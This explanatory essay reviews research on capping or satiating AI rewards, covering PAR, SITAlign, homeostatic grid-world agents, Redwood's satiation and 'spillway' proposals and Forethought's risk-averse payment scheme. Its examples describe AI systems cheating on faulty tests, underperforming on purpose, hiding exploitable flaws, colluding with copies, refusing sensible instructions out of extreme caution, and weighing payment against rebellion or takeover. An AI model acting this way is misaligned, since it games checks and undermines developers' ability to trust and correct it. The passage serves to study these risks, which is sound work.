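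Fu and colleagues compared PAR with several other ways of adjusting the reward. The table gives some of the results after one pass through the training data. The win rate is corrected for length because judges tend to favour longer responses.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model | Average length of response |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 50% | 899 |
| Unadjusted reward | 0.1% | 2,008 |
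| Limited to one standard deviation either side of a running average | 0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest rewards so far | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The unadjusted reward made the model much worse, while PAR improved it. The method in the third row also limited the reward, but its limits moved with the average reward, so the ceiling could rise as the model learned to score higher. This probably doesn't fully explain that method's poor result, because the limits in the fourth row also moved and that model did well.

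A fixed ceiling can also fail if it is in the wrong place. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid whose rise was centred 3 points above the starting model's score. The model learned slowly at first. It overoptimized later in training, probably because the reward was still rising steeply at scores that no longer tracked quality.

PAR seems to help mainly by keeping training stable. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward the language model will earn. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unreliable, which causes erratic changes in the language model. PAR helped less with GRPO, an algorithm with no separate critic. It also made little difference for Qwen3-4B, which didn't collapse under the unadjusted reward. In other experiments, the win rates of two larger models, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, collapsed under the unadjusted reward but stayed high with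 PAR. Fu and colleagues say that PAR has a limited effect on the best win rate reached during training. It mainly keeps the model near its best for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

They also prove that if the reward at every step is between −1 and 1, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. They used γ = 0.999, which makes the limit a million, so the theorem gives little assurance in practice.

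Response length is the experiment's only clear measure of something that developers might not want to grow. Responses became about a third longer with PAR but more than twice as long with the unadjusted reward, so the ceiling limited the padding without preventing it. The win rate may reflect other qualities that the reward model misses, but only those the judging model detects. Two of the researchers checked 200 comparisons by hand and preferred the PAR-trained model in 70 and 71.5 per cent of them, close to the AI judge's 68.5 per cent. They didn't check a model trained on the unadjusted reward, so their results are stronger evidence that the judge is reliable than that the ceiling is useful.

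Rewards for verifiable answers can be bounded by design, since an answer is either right or wrong. But Fu and colleagues cite work showing that rewarding only the outcome can reinforce invalid reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. If the reward does not increase once the answer is correct, the model has no incentive to make its reasoning worse or to correct invalid steps.

### Good enough on one score, best on another

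*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea of satisficing to a language model as it writes, without further training. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, and requires another, such as harmlessness, only to reach a threshold. At each step, SITAlign considers ten possible tokens (words or fragments of words), estimates how the finished response would score after each, and favours those with a high combined score. The weight on harmlessness in that score falls to zero when the threshold doesn't affect the choice.

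To justify a threshold, the researchers scored a model's responses for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0 and asked GPT-4 whether each was harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of the responses that scored −12 or more to be harmless, so the researchers concluded that maximizing the score was unnecessary. But GPT-4's yes-or-no judgments may have the same ceiling effect as yes-or-no questions about happiness. A threshold of −12 would let through some responses that GPT-4 judged harmful. SITAlign applies the threshold to the expected score, so an individual response can fall below it.

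SITAlign did 22.3 per cent better on helpfulness, according to GPT-4's comparisons, than a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the two rewards. The other method did better on harmlessness. Raising SITAlign's threshold improved harmlessness slightly until it levelled off, but reduced helpfulness.

Here, a cap on one reward leaves room to pursue another. Once a response is harmless enough, the method can choose words for their helpfulness alone, and it sets no limit on the helpfulness reward. The threshold does not improve a quality that neither reward measures, such as factual accuracy in a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, unless that quality happens to accompany helpfulness. The researchers leave the effect of thresholds on overoptimization for future work.

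Thresholds for language models don't show how much of a physical resource an agent would use. Das (2023), in *Several Consequences of Optimality*, measured resource use in a simulation of 25 agents. Each agent had a sack with a weight limit and ten items to choose from, each with its own weight and value. The agents searched by trial and error for the most valuable selection that would fit, and Das counted the weight of the items they chose as consumption.

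When every agent tried to find the best selection, they used up the supply of the most popular item after about 1,600 rounds. When some agents could find the best selection faster, the supply ran out after about 1,200 rounds. When most agents settled for a worse selection, consumption stayed well below the supply for all 2,000 rounds.

Das also varied how much of the best possible value agents would accept. Agents consumed at most 30,000 units of resources when they accepted 50 to 80 per cent, about 7 per cent more at 90 per cent, and a further 30 per cent more at 100 per cent. Accepting 90 per cent instead of 100 therefore reduced consumption by almost a quarter.

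Part of this saving comes from the model's design. All the agents have the same best selection, so their demand converges on the same five items as they improve. The agents also have no other use for their spare capacity, and they don't use it to become more certain of their results. The simulation shows how much slack a lower target could create if agents left it unused, but it doesn't test whether they would.

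### Rewards for relieving needs

Living things keep quantities such as body temperature within a healthy range, a process called homeostasis. An agent with a homeostatic reward gains reward for bringing a quantity back to its set level. If it also loses reward for overshooting, it has a reason to stop at that level, whereas a cap on reward only removes the reason to continue.

Roland Pihlakas has argued for training AI systems on homeostatic goals, which involve keeping a quantity at a set level. In 2025, he and colleagues published BioBlue, a set of tests of whether language models do this or keep increasing the quantity. The models failed systematically, in ways that resembled an agent maximizing without limit. Pihlakas concluded that language models don't reliably follow homeostatic goals without further training. In a related set of small simulated worlds, standard reinforcement-learning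 algorithms also performed poorly, and training agents to imitate good behaviour had not solved the problem. These results concern whether agents can follow a bounded goal at all, and an agent that goes past the set level leaves no slack, whatever its instructions are.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether limiting the total reward for relieving needs would stop agents from exploiting that reward. The agents trained with PPO in two simple grid worlds. In DoorKey, they had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, they had 270 steps to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Agents earned up to 1 point for completing the task, with a small deduction for slowness, so a DoorKey agent that finished in 20 steps earned 0.97.

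The agents also had three needs, which they could relieve by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Each need had a level between 0 and 1, began at 0.5 and grew slightly at every step. The agent's drive, D, was the sum of the squares of the three levels, so it began at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent earned the drive before the step minus the drive after it. When we add these rewards over an episode, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

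(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_(T−1) − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

Because the final drive can't be negative, the agent can never earn more than 0.75 by relieving its needs.

In some runs, Metoyer also gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it at the start earns the full 0.75 at once. If the needs then grow by 1/160 per step, the agent loses about 0.012 over ten idle steps and a second reset recovers only that amount, so repeated resets gain nothing. The best plan is to reset once or twice and complete the task. In all 200 layouts Metoyer checked for each task, a plan of this kind earned at least 1.46, about twice what an agent could earn without completing the task.

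The agents did not learn this plan. The table gives the number of runs, out of 20 per setting, in which they learned to complete the task reliably. Normalization, which is optional, rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Without the reset | With the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 | 1 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 | 0 |
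| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 | 1 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 | 0 |

In total, the DoorKey agents succeeded in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and 2 of 80 with it. With normalization on, agents with no reward for relieving needs succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, so a reward that agents could grant themselves was worse than none. Without the reset, the same reward helped a lot, at least when needs grew slowly.

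The agents that could reset their needs did not become skilled at doing so. Their choices stayed close to random, and in some settings they used the reset less often than chance. They picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of DoorKey episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent, and their episodes lasted more than 600 steps on average. In a later test, they still earned 93 to 96 per cent of the possible reward for relieving needs. They had enough of the capped reward and hundreds of steps to spare, but they had not learned to use those steps for the task, even though it also earned reward.

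Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting almost at random resets often enough to keep its needs low, so it earns nearly all of the 0.75 without learning anything. The frequent small rewards for relief may then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

A cap on the total still matters. With normalization off, Metoyer also tried an uncapped bonus that gave a fixed reward for each event, such as picking up an object. In all 20 runs, agents collected it repeatedly, with about 297 pick-ups per episode, while no agent with the capped reward did this. With normalization on, however, agents with the capped reward in DoorKey repeatedly picked up and dropped the key in 18 of 20 runs when needs grew by 1/30 per step, even though the cap meant they couldn't gain from it. In KeyCorridor, agents repeated the pick-ups early in training but had almost all stopped by the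 end.

A large enough penalty for each reset solved the problem, as a resource price did for the diving club's buyer. In DoorKey with slow-growing needs and normalization on, agents succeeded in 1 run out of 20 with no penalty, 3 with a penalty of 0.01 points per reset, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1 or 1. Metoyer didn't try penalties between 0.01 and 0.1. An agent that acts at random resets about 91 times in a full episode, so it would lose 0.91 points with a penalty of 0.01 and 9.1 with a penalty of 0.1. With the 0.1 penalty, agents still learned more slowly than they did without a reset action. The penalty also covered only one shortcut, which the designer already knew about, whereas a general resource price has to cover shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

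This single-author study used two small grid worlds, one learning algorithm and essentially one set of training settings. Metoyer did not vary how strongly PPO encourages random behaviour, which could matter because the failed agents stayed almost random. The software also missed some events, such as door openings in the first episode of each training environment. This does not affect the limit of 0.75, but better detection might have changed how the agents learned. Metoyer wrote down predictions before most of the experiments and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed, including the prediction that agents would keep resetting at a penalty of 0.1. The calculations showing that completing the task earns more reward were done after the experiments, and they assume that the agent can see the whole grid, which these agents could not.

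An agent that found the best plan would complete the task, so the study is evidence about how agents learn and doesn't refute the argument that a cap removes the incentive to go too far. Metoyer speculates that something similar could happen in language model training if a reward that a model can give itself is combined with a rare reward for completing a task, but the experiments don't test this.

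## Proposals to satisfy or satiate AI systems

Metoyer's agents could relieve their own needs at any time, but this did not lead them to the task. In 2026, two research groups suggested deliberately using satiable wants. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed that developers satisfy some of an AI system's wants themselves. Forethought proposed training systems to value each extra dollar less than the last, so that a small payment is enough to secure their cooperation.

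### Giving a system what it cheaply wants

Training can give an AI system preferences that its developers did not intend, meaning tendencies to choose whatever brings a certain result. Developers could satisfy some of these with almost no resources. Alex Mallen's main example in *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* is a system that prefers to get a high score for its work. If developers withhold the score, the system's best way to get it may be to cheat or hide mistakes. They could give it the score instead.

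Mallen compares this want to hunger. Almost anyone would steal if that were the only way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure nobody has to. Hunger is useful to someone who controls the food, since a hungry dog may work harder for treats. But a hungry dog is less helpful when the trainer can't see it or when spilled food is nearby. Mallen thinks AI safety research is often like this, because people can't easily check whether the work is good.

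The proposal is to give a system nearly everything it wants that is cheap to provide, as long as developers don't catch it undermining their control. To find out how much is enough, developers would offer it real choices between a certain payment S and a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of the cheap outcome it wants most and a 1 per cent chance of a neutral outcome, such as an average score. They would adjust S until the system was roughly indifferent. If the system values its favourite cheap outcome at 1 and the neutral one at 0, S is then worth about 0.99 to it.

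Suppose this system could also get its favourite outcome by seizing control, and would get the neutral one if it failed. If it believes with probability c that developers will pay, cooperating is worth 0.99c, so it should rebel only if its chance of success is higher than that. If it trusts them completely, the threshold is 99 per cent, but with c = 0.6 it is 59 per cent. The calculation fails if the system also has wants that take a lot of resources to satisfy, and payment would not deter a system that is almost certain to win, or wrongly believes that it is.

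Finding out what a system wants may be the hardest step. The system might doubt the offer, or hide a want that it expects developers to dislike. Mallen tried the procedure informally on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a charity donation as the certain payment. In one trial the model reluctantly chose the donation, but the alternative had mistakenly been set up so that it could not be better. In the other, with the mistake corrected, the model accepted neither option. It generally denied having wants of this kind. The method also can't handle a want that covers all of a system's tasks at once, such as having its weights (the numbers that define the model) stored forever. Developers will either store the weights or not, so they can't honestly offer both.

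### Slack in motivation

Once a want is satisfied, the system's other motives decide what it does. Suppose a system maximizes 100s + m, where s is its score, from 0 to 1, and m is how well an action serves its other motives. It has to write a program, but one test is faulty, so no correct program can pass it. The table compares a system whose other motive is to help with one whose other motive is to gain power.

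| Action | Score, s | m if it wants to help | m if it wants power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat on the tests | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Write a correct program and report the fault | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hide a flaw that it can exploit later | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both systems cheat, because cheating is worth 100 and anything else is worth 1. If developers promise a score of 1 whatever the system does, all three actions earn the same 100 and m determines the choice. The first system then writes the correct program and the second hides the flaw. The other motives have a hundredth of the weight, but that no longer matters, just as a slight fondness for brass fittings was enough to use up the diving club's spare money. This slack in motivation is freedom to choose between actions rather than unspent money, and it helps people only if the remaining motives are good.

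A system loses the payment if developers catch it, which limits the effect of a bad motive. If developers would catch the hidden flaw with probability d, hiding it is worth 101(1 − d) to the second system and the correct program is worth 100, so the system hides the flaw only if d is below about 1 per cent.

Mallen gives the example of a system with 90 per cent easily satisfied motives and 10 per cent ambitious ones. Satisfying the first kind would make it in effect fully ambitious, although still unusually averse to getting caught. Developers would therefore need evidence that nearly all of its unintended motives are easily satisfied, which is much harder to establish than that some are. Mallen thinks the case for the proposal is strongest for an early system that mostly wants to help and can't yet overpower its developers, but does careless safety research because it wants to score well.

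A satisfied system might also try less hard. The wish for a score may be what keeps it working after its program has failed the tests ten times. Developers could offer a small extra reward for good work, but they can only reward quality that they can recognise. They could also train the system to work hard while satisfied, though it might then stop caring much about the reward. Readers of Mallen's draft disagreed about this more than anything else. Some saw no reason for effort to fall, and others thought the problem would almost certainly make the proposal unworkable. Mallen argues that a fall in effort would be partly reassuring, since a system that doesn't pursue its score single-mindedly in a new situation is less likely to seize power for the sake of that score.

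### Building one wish that developers can satisfy

A system may have learned to cheat on a certain kind of test out of habit, without pursuing any goal, and satisfying its wants would not stop this. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* therefore proposes shaping what the system wants before reinforcement learning starts. Reward hacking means earning reward in training without doing the intended task. Flawed tests encourage it, and it can generalize into broader misbehaviour, such as deception or seeking power. The system would be given one harmless wish that explains the cheating, so that training strengthens this wish instead of something worse. A spillway is the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam.

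Under this proposal, the AI wants to score well on the current task, by whatever criteria the developers describe. The score doesn't have to be a number stored anywhere. A student can want to deserve a top grade and still take pride in the work if the teacher writes down the wrong mark. In deployment, developers tell the AI that every action will get the highest score. If its program doesn't work, the AI should then reason that cheating would gain it nothing, try to fix the program, and tell the user if it can't.

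Promising an AI system the score it wants works only if the system believes the promise and its wish for a high score stays the same as it reflects, learns or meets people trying to manipulate it. The wish should also cover only the current task, because a system that cared about the scores of other copies of itself would have a reason to collude with them. Most of the cheating must come from this wish, because a promised score would not stop cheating that comes from reflexes. Redwood Research hopes that training will strengthen a prominent wish more readily than it creates new reflexes.

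Good motives must also survive training, which is the main uncertainty. A desire for a high score is enough on its own to earn the maximum reward, so it might displace the desire to help. Later training in good behaviour might not fix this, since the system could behave well just to score well. Redwood suggests linking the desire for a high score to good motives from the start, so that strengthening one also strengthens the other.

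The proposal carries other risks. Teaching a system that chasing scores is acceptable might make it cheat earlier and more often. Skills learned in pursuit of a score might be unavailable once the score is guaranteed. A system with one unified goal could plan deception better than one with a collection of habits. Explaining the scheme to a system might also make it think more about how to resist training. Redwood accepts that a developer who is confident of producing a system with the right motives may not want to take these risks.

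### A first experiment

*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* reports a first test on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers first trained it on about 5 million tokens of invented documents, mixed with ordinary web text, about a fictional AI called PRISM-4 that mildly wants a score of 1 and stops caring about its score once developers promise it a 1. They then gave the model a warm start by training it on 200 programming problems in which PRISM-4, with no promised score, decides to cheat.

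Next, the researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning on 93 problems, each with one faulty test. The model could see all the tests, so it could get full marks by writing the expected answers into its program. They then promised it a score of 1 and measured cheating on 10 new problems. For comparison, they tried inoculation prompting, in which a model is told to cheat during training so that it associates cheating with the instruction rather than with its normal behaviour.

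| Method | Cheating on the new problems |
|---|---|
| Spillway with the warm start | about 10% |
| Spillway without the warm start | about 100% |
| Best general instruction to cheat | about 50% |
| Instruction describing the exact way to cheat | about 0% |

The promise can therefore greatly reduce cheating that training has just rewarded. But the comparison gives the spillway method an advantage, because the models in the last two rows had no preparatory training. The warm start also used the same kind of cheating as the later training, and developers who knew what cheating to expect could often detect and penalize it.

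It is also unclear why the model stopped cheating. In one of the warm-start examples, PRISM-4 reasons that it would write a correct program if its score were already guaranteed. The model may have copied this description instead of becoming indifferent to its score. When no score was promised, it cheated even on simple problems whose tests were correct, where an honest program would have earned the same score. Wanting a score doesn't explain that, and the researchers accept that the model had not learned the intended motives.

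Another possibility is that the warm start left less for reinforcement learning to teach. After the warm start, the model already cheated about 40 per cent of the time without the promise and almost never with it. Models that learned more cheating during training tended to cheat more afterwards, though the researchers identified six of their 95 runs that didn't fit this pattern. One reader of *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* asked for a useful control, giving the warm start to the ordinary model without the invented documents.

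Every training problem was faulty, so the model gained no useful skill, and leaving it untrained would have been best. The experiment therefore can't show whether a satisfied model keeps its abilities or its effort. The researchers want to test that in more realistic training, and to see whether a warm start with simple cheating also works when reinforcement learning rewards cheating that is harder to detect.

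### Systems that value each extra dollar less

Redwood's proposal concerns a score that developers control, while Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, concerns money, computing power and other real resources. They recommend training AI systems to prefer, for example, $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble is worth $50 on average, but an agent that values each extra dollar less than the last may still turn it down.

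Their preferred formula for the value of wealth w, in dollars, is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where a larger α means a stronger dislike of risk. With α = 0.01, $40 is worth 0.330. The gamble is worth half of u(100), which is 0.316, so the system takes the $40. It would value the gamble the same as about $38 for certain.

Suppose that a system wants to make paperclips and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. If each dollar buys the same number of paperclips and the system wants as many as possible on average, developers would have to offer it more than half of everything. With the formula above, even the whole universe is worth no more than 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. If failure leaves the system with nothing and it believes that developers will pay with probability p, a payment x is enough when

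p(1 − e^(−αx)) > r,

where r is its chance of rebelling successfully. This means that x must be more than (1/α) ln(p/(p − r)). The table shows the payment needed when α = 0.01.

| Chance that developers pay | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | $393 |
| 90% | 50% | $81 |
| 90% | 89% | $450 |
| 90% | 89.99% | $910 |
| 90% | 90% or more | No amount is enough |

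The payment needed to prevent rebellion stays small until rebellion is as likely to succeed as the developers are to pay, and then no payment is enough. Forethought calculates that a total of $394 is worth about 10 cents a day to a system that discounts future money by 10 per cent a year. Developers could afford to pay many times more in case they had misjudged the system.

The value of α doesn't need to be exact. If α is one ten-thousandth as large, the payment in the first row rises to about $3.9 million, which Forethought thinks could still be worthwhile for a very capable system. But a system that is too risk-averse may prefer a small theft that is likely to succeed to a larger payment that is less certain. Suppose that a system has a choice between a 51 per cent chance of earning $394 and a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10. It cooperates if α is 0.01 but steals if α is above about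 0.07.

Developers could use payments to get more than obedience. If they let a system spend a modest sum as it liked and it bought paperclips, they would learn its goal. They could also pay it to do good work on tasks that it would otherwise do badly on purpose. If doing a task well would lower its chance of successful rebellion from 50 to 49 per cent, the system with α = 0.01 would do so for about $2.

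### Diminishing value and a hard cap

Diminishing marginal value alone doesn't make cooperation cheap. If a system's value for money were log(1 + w), with the same odds as in the first row, and success were worth 10²⁰ dollars, developers would have to offer about 4 × 10¹⁹ dollars, or two-fifths of that amount. Cooperation is cheap under the Forethought formula because value has a ceiling, though no satiation point.

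Utility with a hard cap is also bounded. Suppose a system's utility rises in proportion to money up to $400 and then stops rising. If it had a 51 per cent chance of being paid if it cooperates and a 50 per cent chance of rebelling successfully, it would cooperate for about $392, almost the same as before. But it would prefer an even chance of $100 to a certain $40, because it is risk-neutral below the cap.

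The difference is larger once the system has been paid. If the capped system is sure of keeping its $400, it gains nothing from rebelling, even if success is certain, but it also has no use for further wages. It then acts on its other motives, as in Redwood's proposal. The system with the smooth curve still prefers more money, so developers can keep paying it for work, but it also remains slightly drawn to rebellion. A guaranteed $800 is worth 0.9997 to it, so if failure would cost it that money, it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97 per cent.

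The smooth curve also keeps the system's attitude to risk constant. If the system already has w dollars that it can't lose, the value of having x more is 1 − e^(−αw)e^(−αx). The factor e^(−αw) is the same for every option, so the system's choices don't depend on how rich it is. The capped system, by contrast, is risk-averse only when a gamble could take it past $400.

Forethought doesn't propose simply teaching systems to want points, because a system might learn to care about points and still want as many paperclips as possible. It would then have a reason to rebel however many points it had. Real resources can buy paperclips, so a system that understands this and consistently avoids risk with money must also have a limited desire for paperclips. Forethought calls this a conjecture, and it assumes that training changes the system's deeper goals rather than its beliefs or consistency.

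### Training for caution

Developers could describe this attitude to money in the documents they use to shape a system's character, or train the system on hypothetical choices. Forethought also suggests paying systems real money. In Resource Lottery Training, developers would offer a system a choice such as $4 for certain or an even chance of $10, and reward the choice that fits the formula. They would run any lottery the system chose and let it spend the winnings on anything they judged safe.

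Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning would add payments to ordinary training. Developers would set each payment so that the system's value for its total wealth rises in step with its reward. If r is the reward at one step, A is the system's wealth before the payment and β is a small constant, then, without discounting, the payment P satisfies

u(A + P) − u(A) = βr.

Over an episode, the intermediate values cancel, as they did for Metoyer's agents, and the total change in u is β times the total reward. A strategy that earns more reward on average therefore earns more u on average, so ordinary training pushes the system to behave as if it valued money according to u. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, a system that starts with nothing gets about $11 for the first unit of reward, $12 for the second and $69 for the ninth. No payment would be large enough for the tenth, so developers must limit the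 total reward or choose a smaller β.

This teaches caution only if an episode has at least three possible outcomes. If the only outcomes are success and failure, any system that prefers more money to less will try to succeed, whatever its attitude to risk. Forethought suggests letting systems bet on their own success in these two-outcome tasks.

### Objections and possible tests

Forethought accepts that the proposal won't restrain a system that is almost certain of taking over. It hopes developers can buy help with safety research from weaker systems before such a system exists. Mallen doubted this in the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, arguing that a developer who is essentially bribing a system gets work only as good as the developer can measure, and that good motives sometimes require taking risks to acquire resources. He preferred to keep the proposal as a backup for when developers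 can't pause and misalignment seems very likely in systems with less than about an 80 per cent chance of taking over. Thornley replied that he also sees it as a safeguard, to use alongside training for good motives.

Thornley endorsed paying AI systems in two stages for work that nobody can yet judge. A system that produced a plan for making a superintelligence safe would get $500 if the plan seemed reasonable, and a bonus a month later if people were still alive. This discourages plans that would fail within the month, but a plan that failed later would still earn the bonus.

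Another objection is that the payments would suppress useful warnings. A commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* argued that it might be better for early systems to attempt takeovers that almost always fail, because people would take a failed attempt more seriously than a system's paid confession. Thornley replied that such systems would need perhaps more than a 1 per cent chance of success before they tried, and that anyone with access to a misaligned system could test it by giving it money and telling it to donate the money. The commenter still thought confessions were much weaker evidence than failed takeovers, but guessed that cautious systems would be better overall. He also worried that companies would retrain their systems until they stopped accepting deals, which could select for more dangerous motives.

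Rivals might try to outbid the developers. According to Forethought, a system that thinks its developers are 51 per cent likely to pay it $394, and a rival at most 50 per cent likely to pay it anything, will stay with the developers even if the rival offers the universe. Trust therefore matters more than the size of the offer, and the system would side with any rival that it trusted sufficiently more.

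The formula also has no lower limit, so although it limits the attraction of taking over, it does not limit how much a system will give up to avoid a disaster. Suppose a system counts each red paperclip as a loss of one dollar. It is offered a gamble that would almost certainly produce an enormous gain but has a one in 100 million chance of producing 2,000 red paperclips. With α = 0.01, the gain is worth at most 1, but the small risk lowers the expected value by about 4.9, so the system refuses. Forethought warns that a system with this attitude to human welfare might refuse sensible instructions, or even try to wipe out humanity to avoid a tiny risk of something worse, so it advises against combining the formula with an unrestricted aim of maximizing welfare.

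The largest uncertainty is whether caution learned with small sums would carry over to a chance of ruling the world. Forethought cites initial experiments in which it carried over substantially but imperfectly to gambles with astronomical stakes. Thornley says in the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* that the models were small, with about 8 billion parameters. The models were choosing between described gambles, and a system that already had hidden aims could pretend to be cautious during training. A larger test might train systems on prizes below $1,000 and check their choices on prizes up to $100,000, but nobody can safely test them with a real opportunity to take over.
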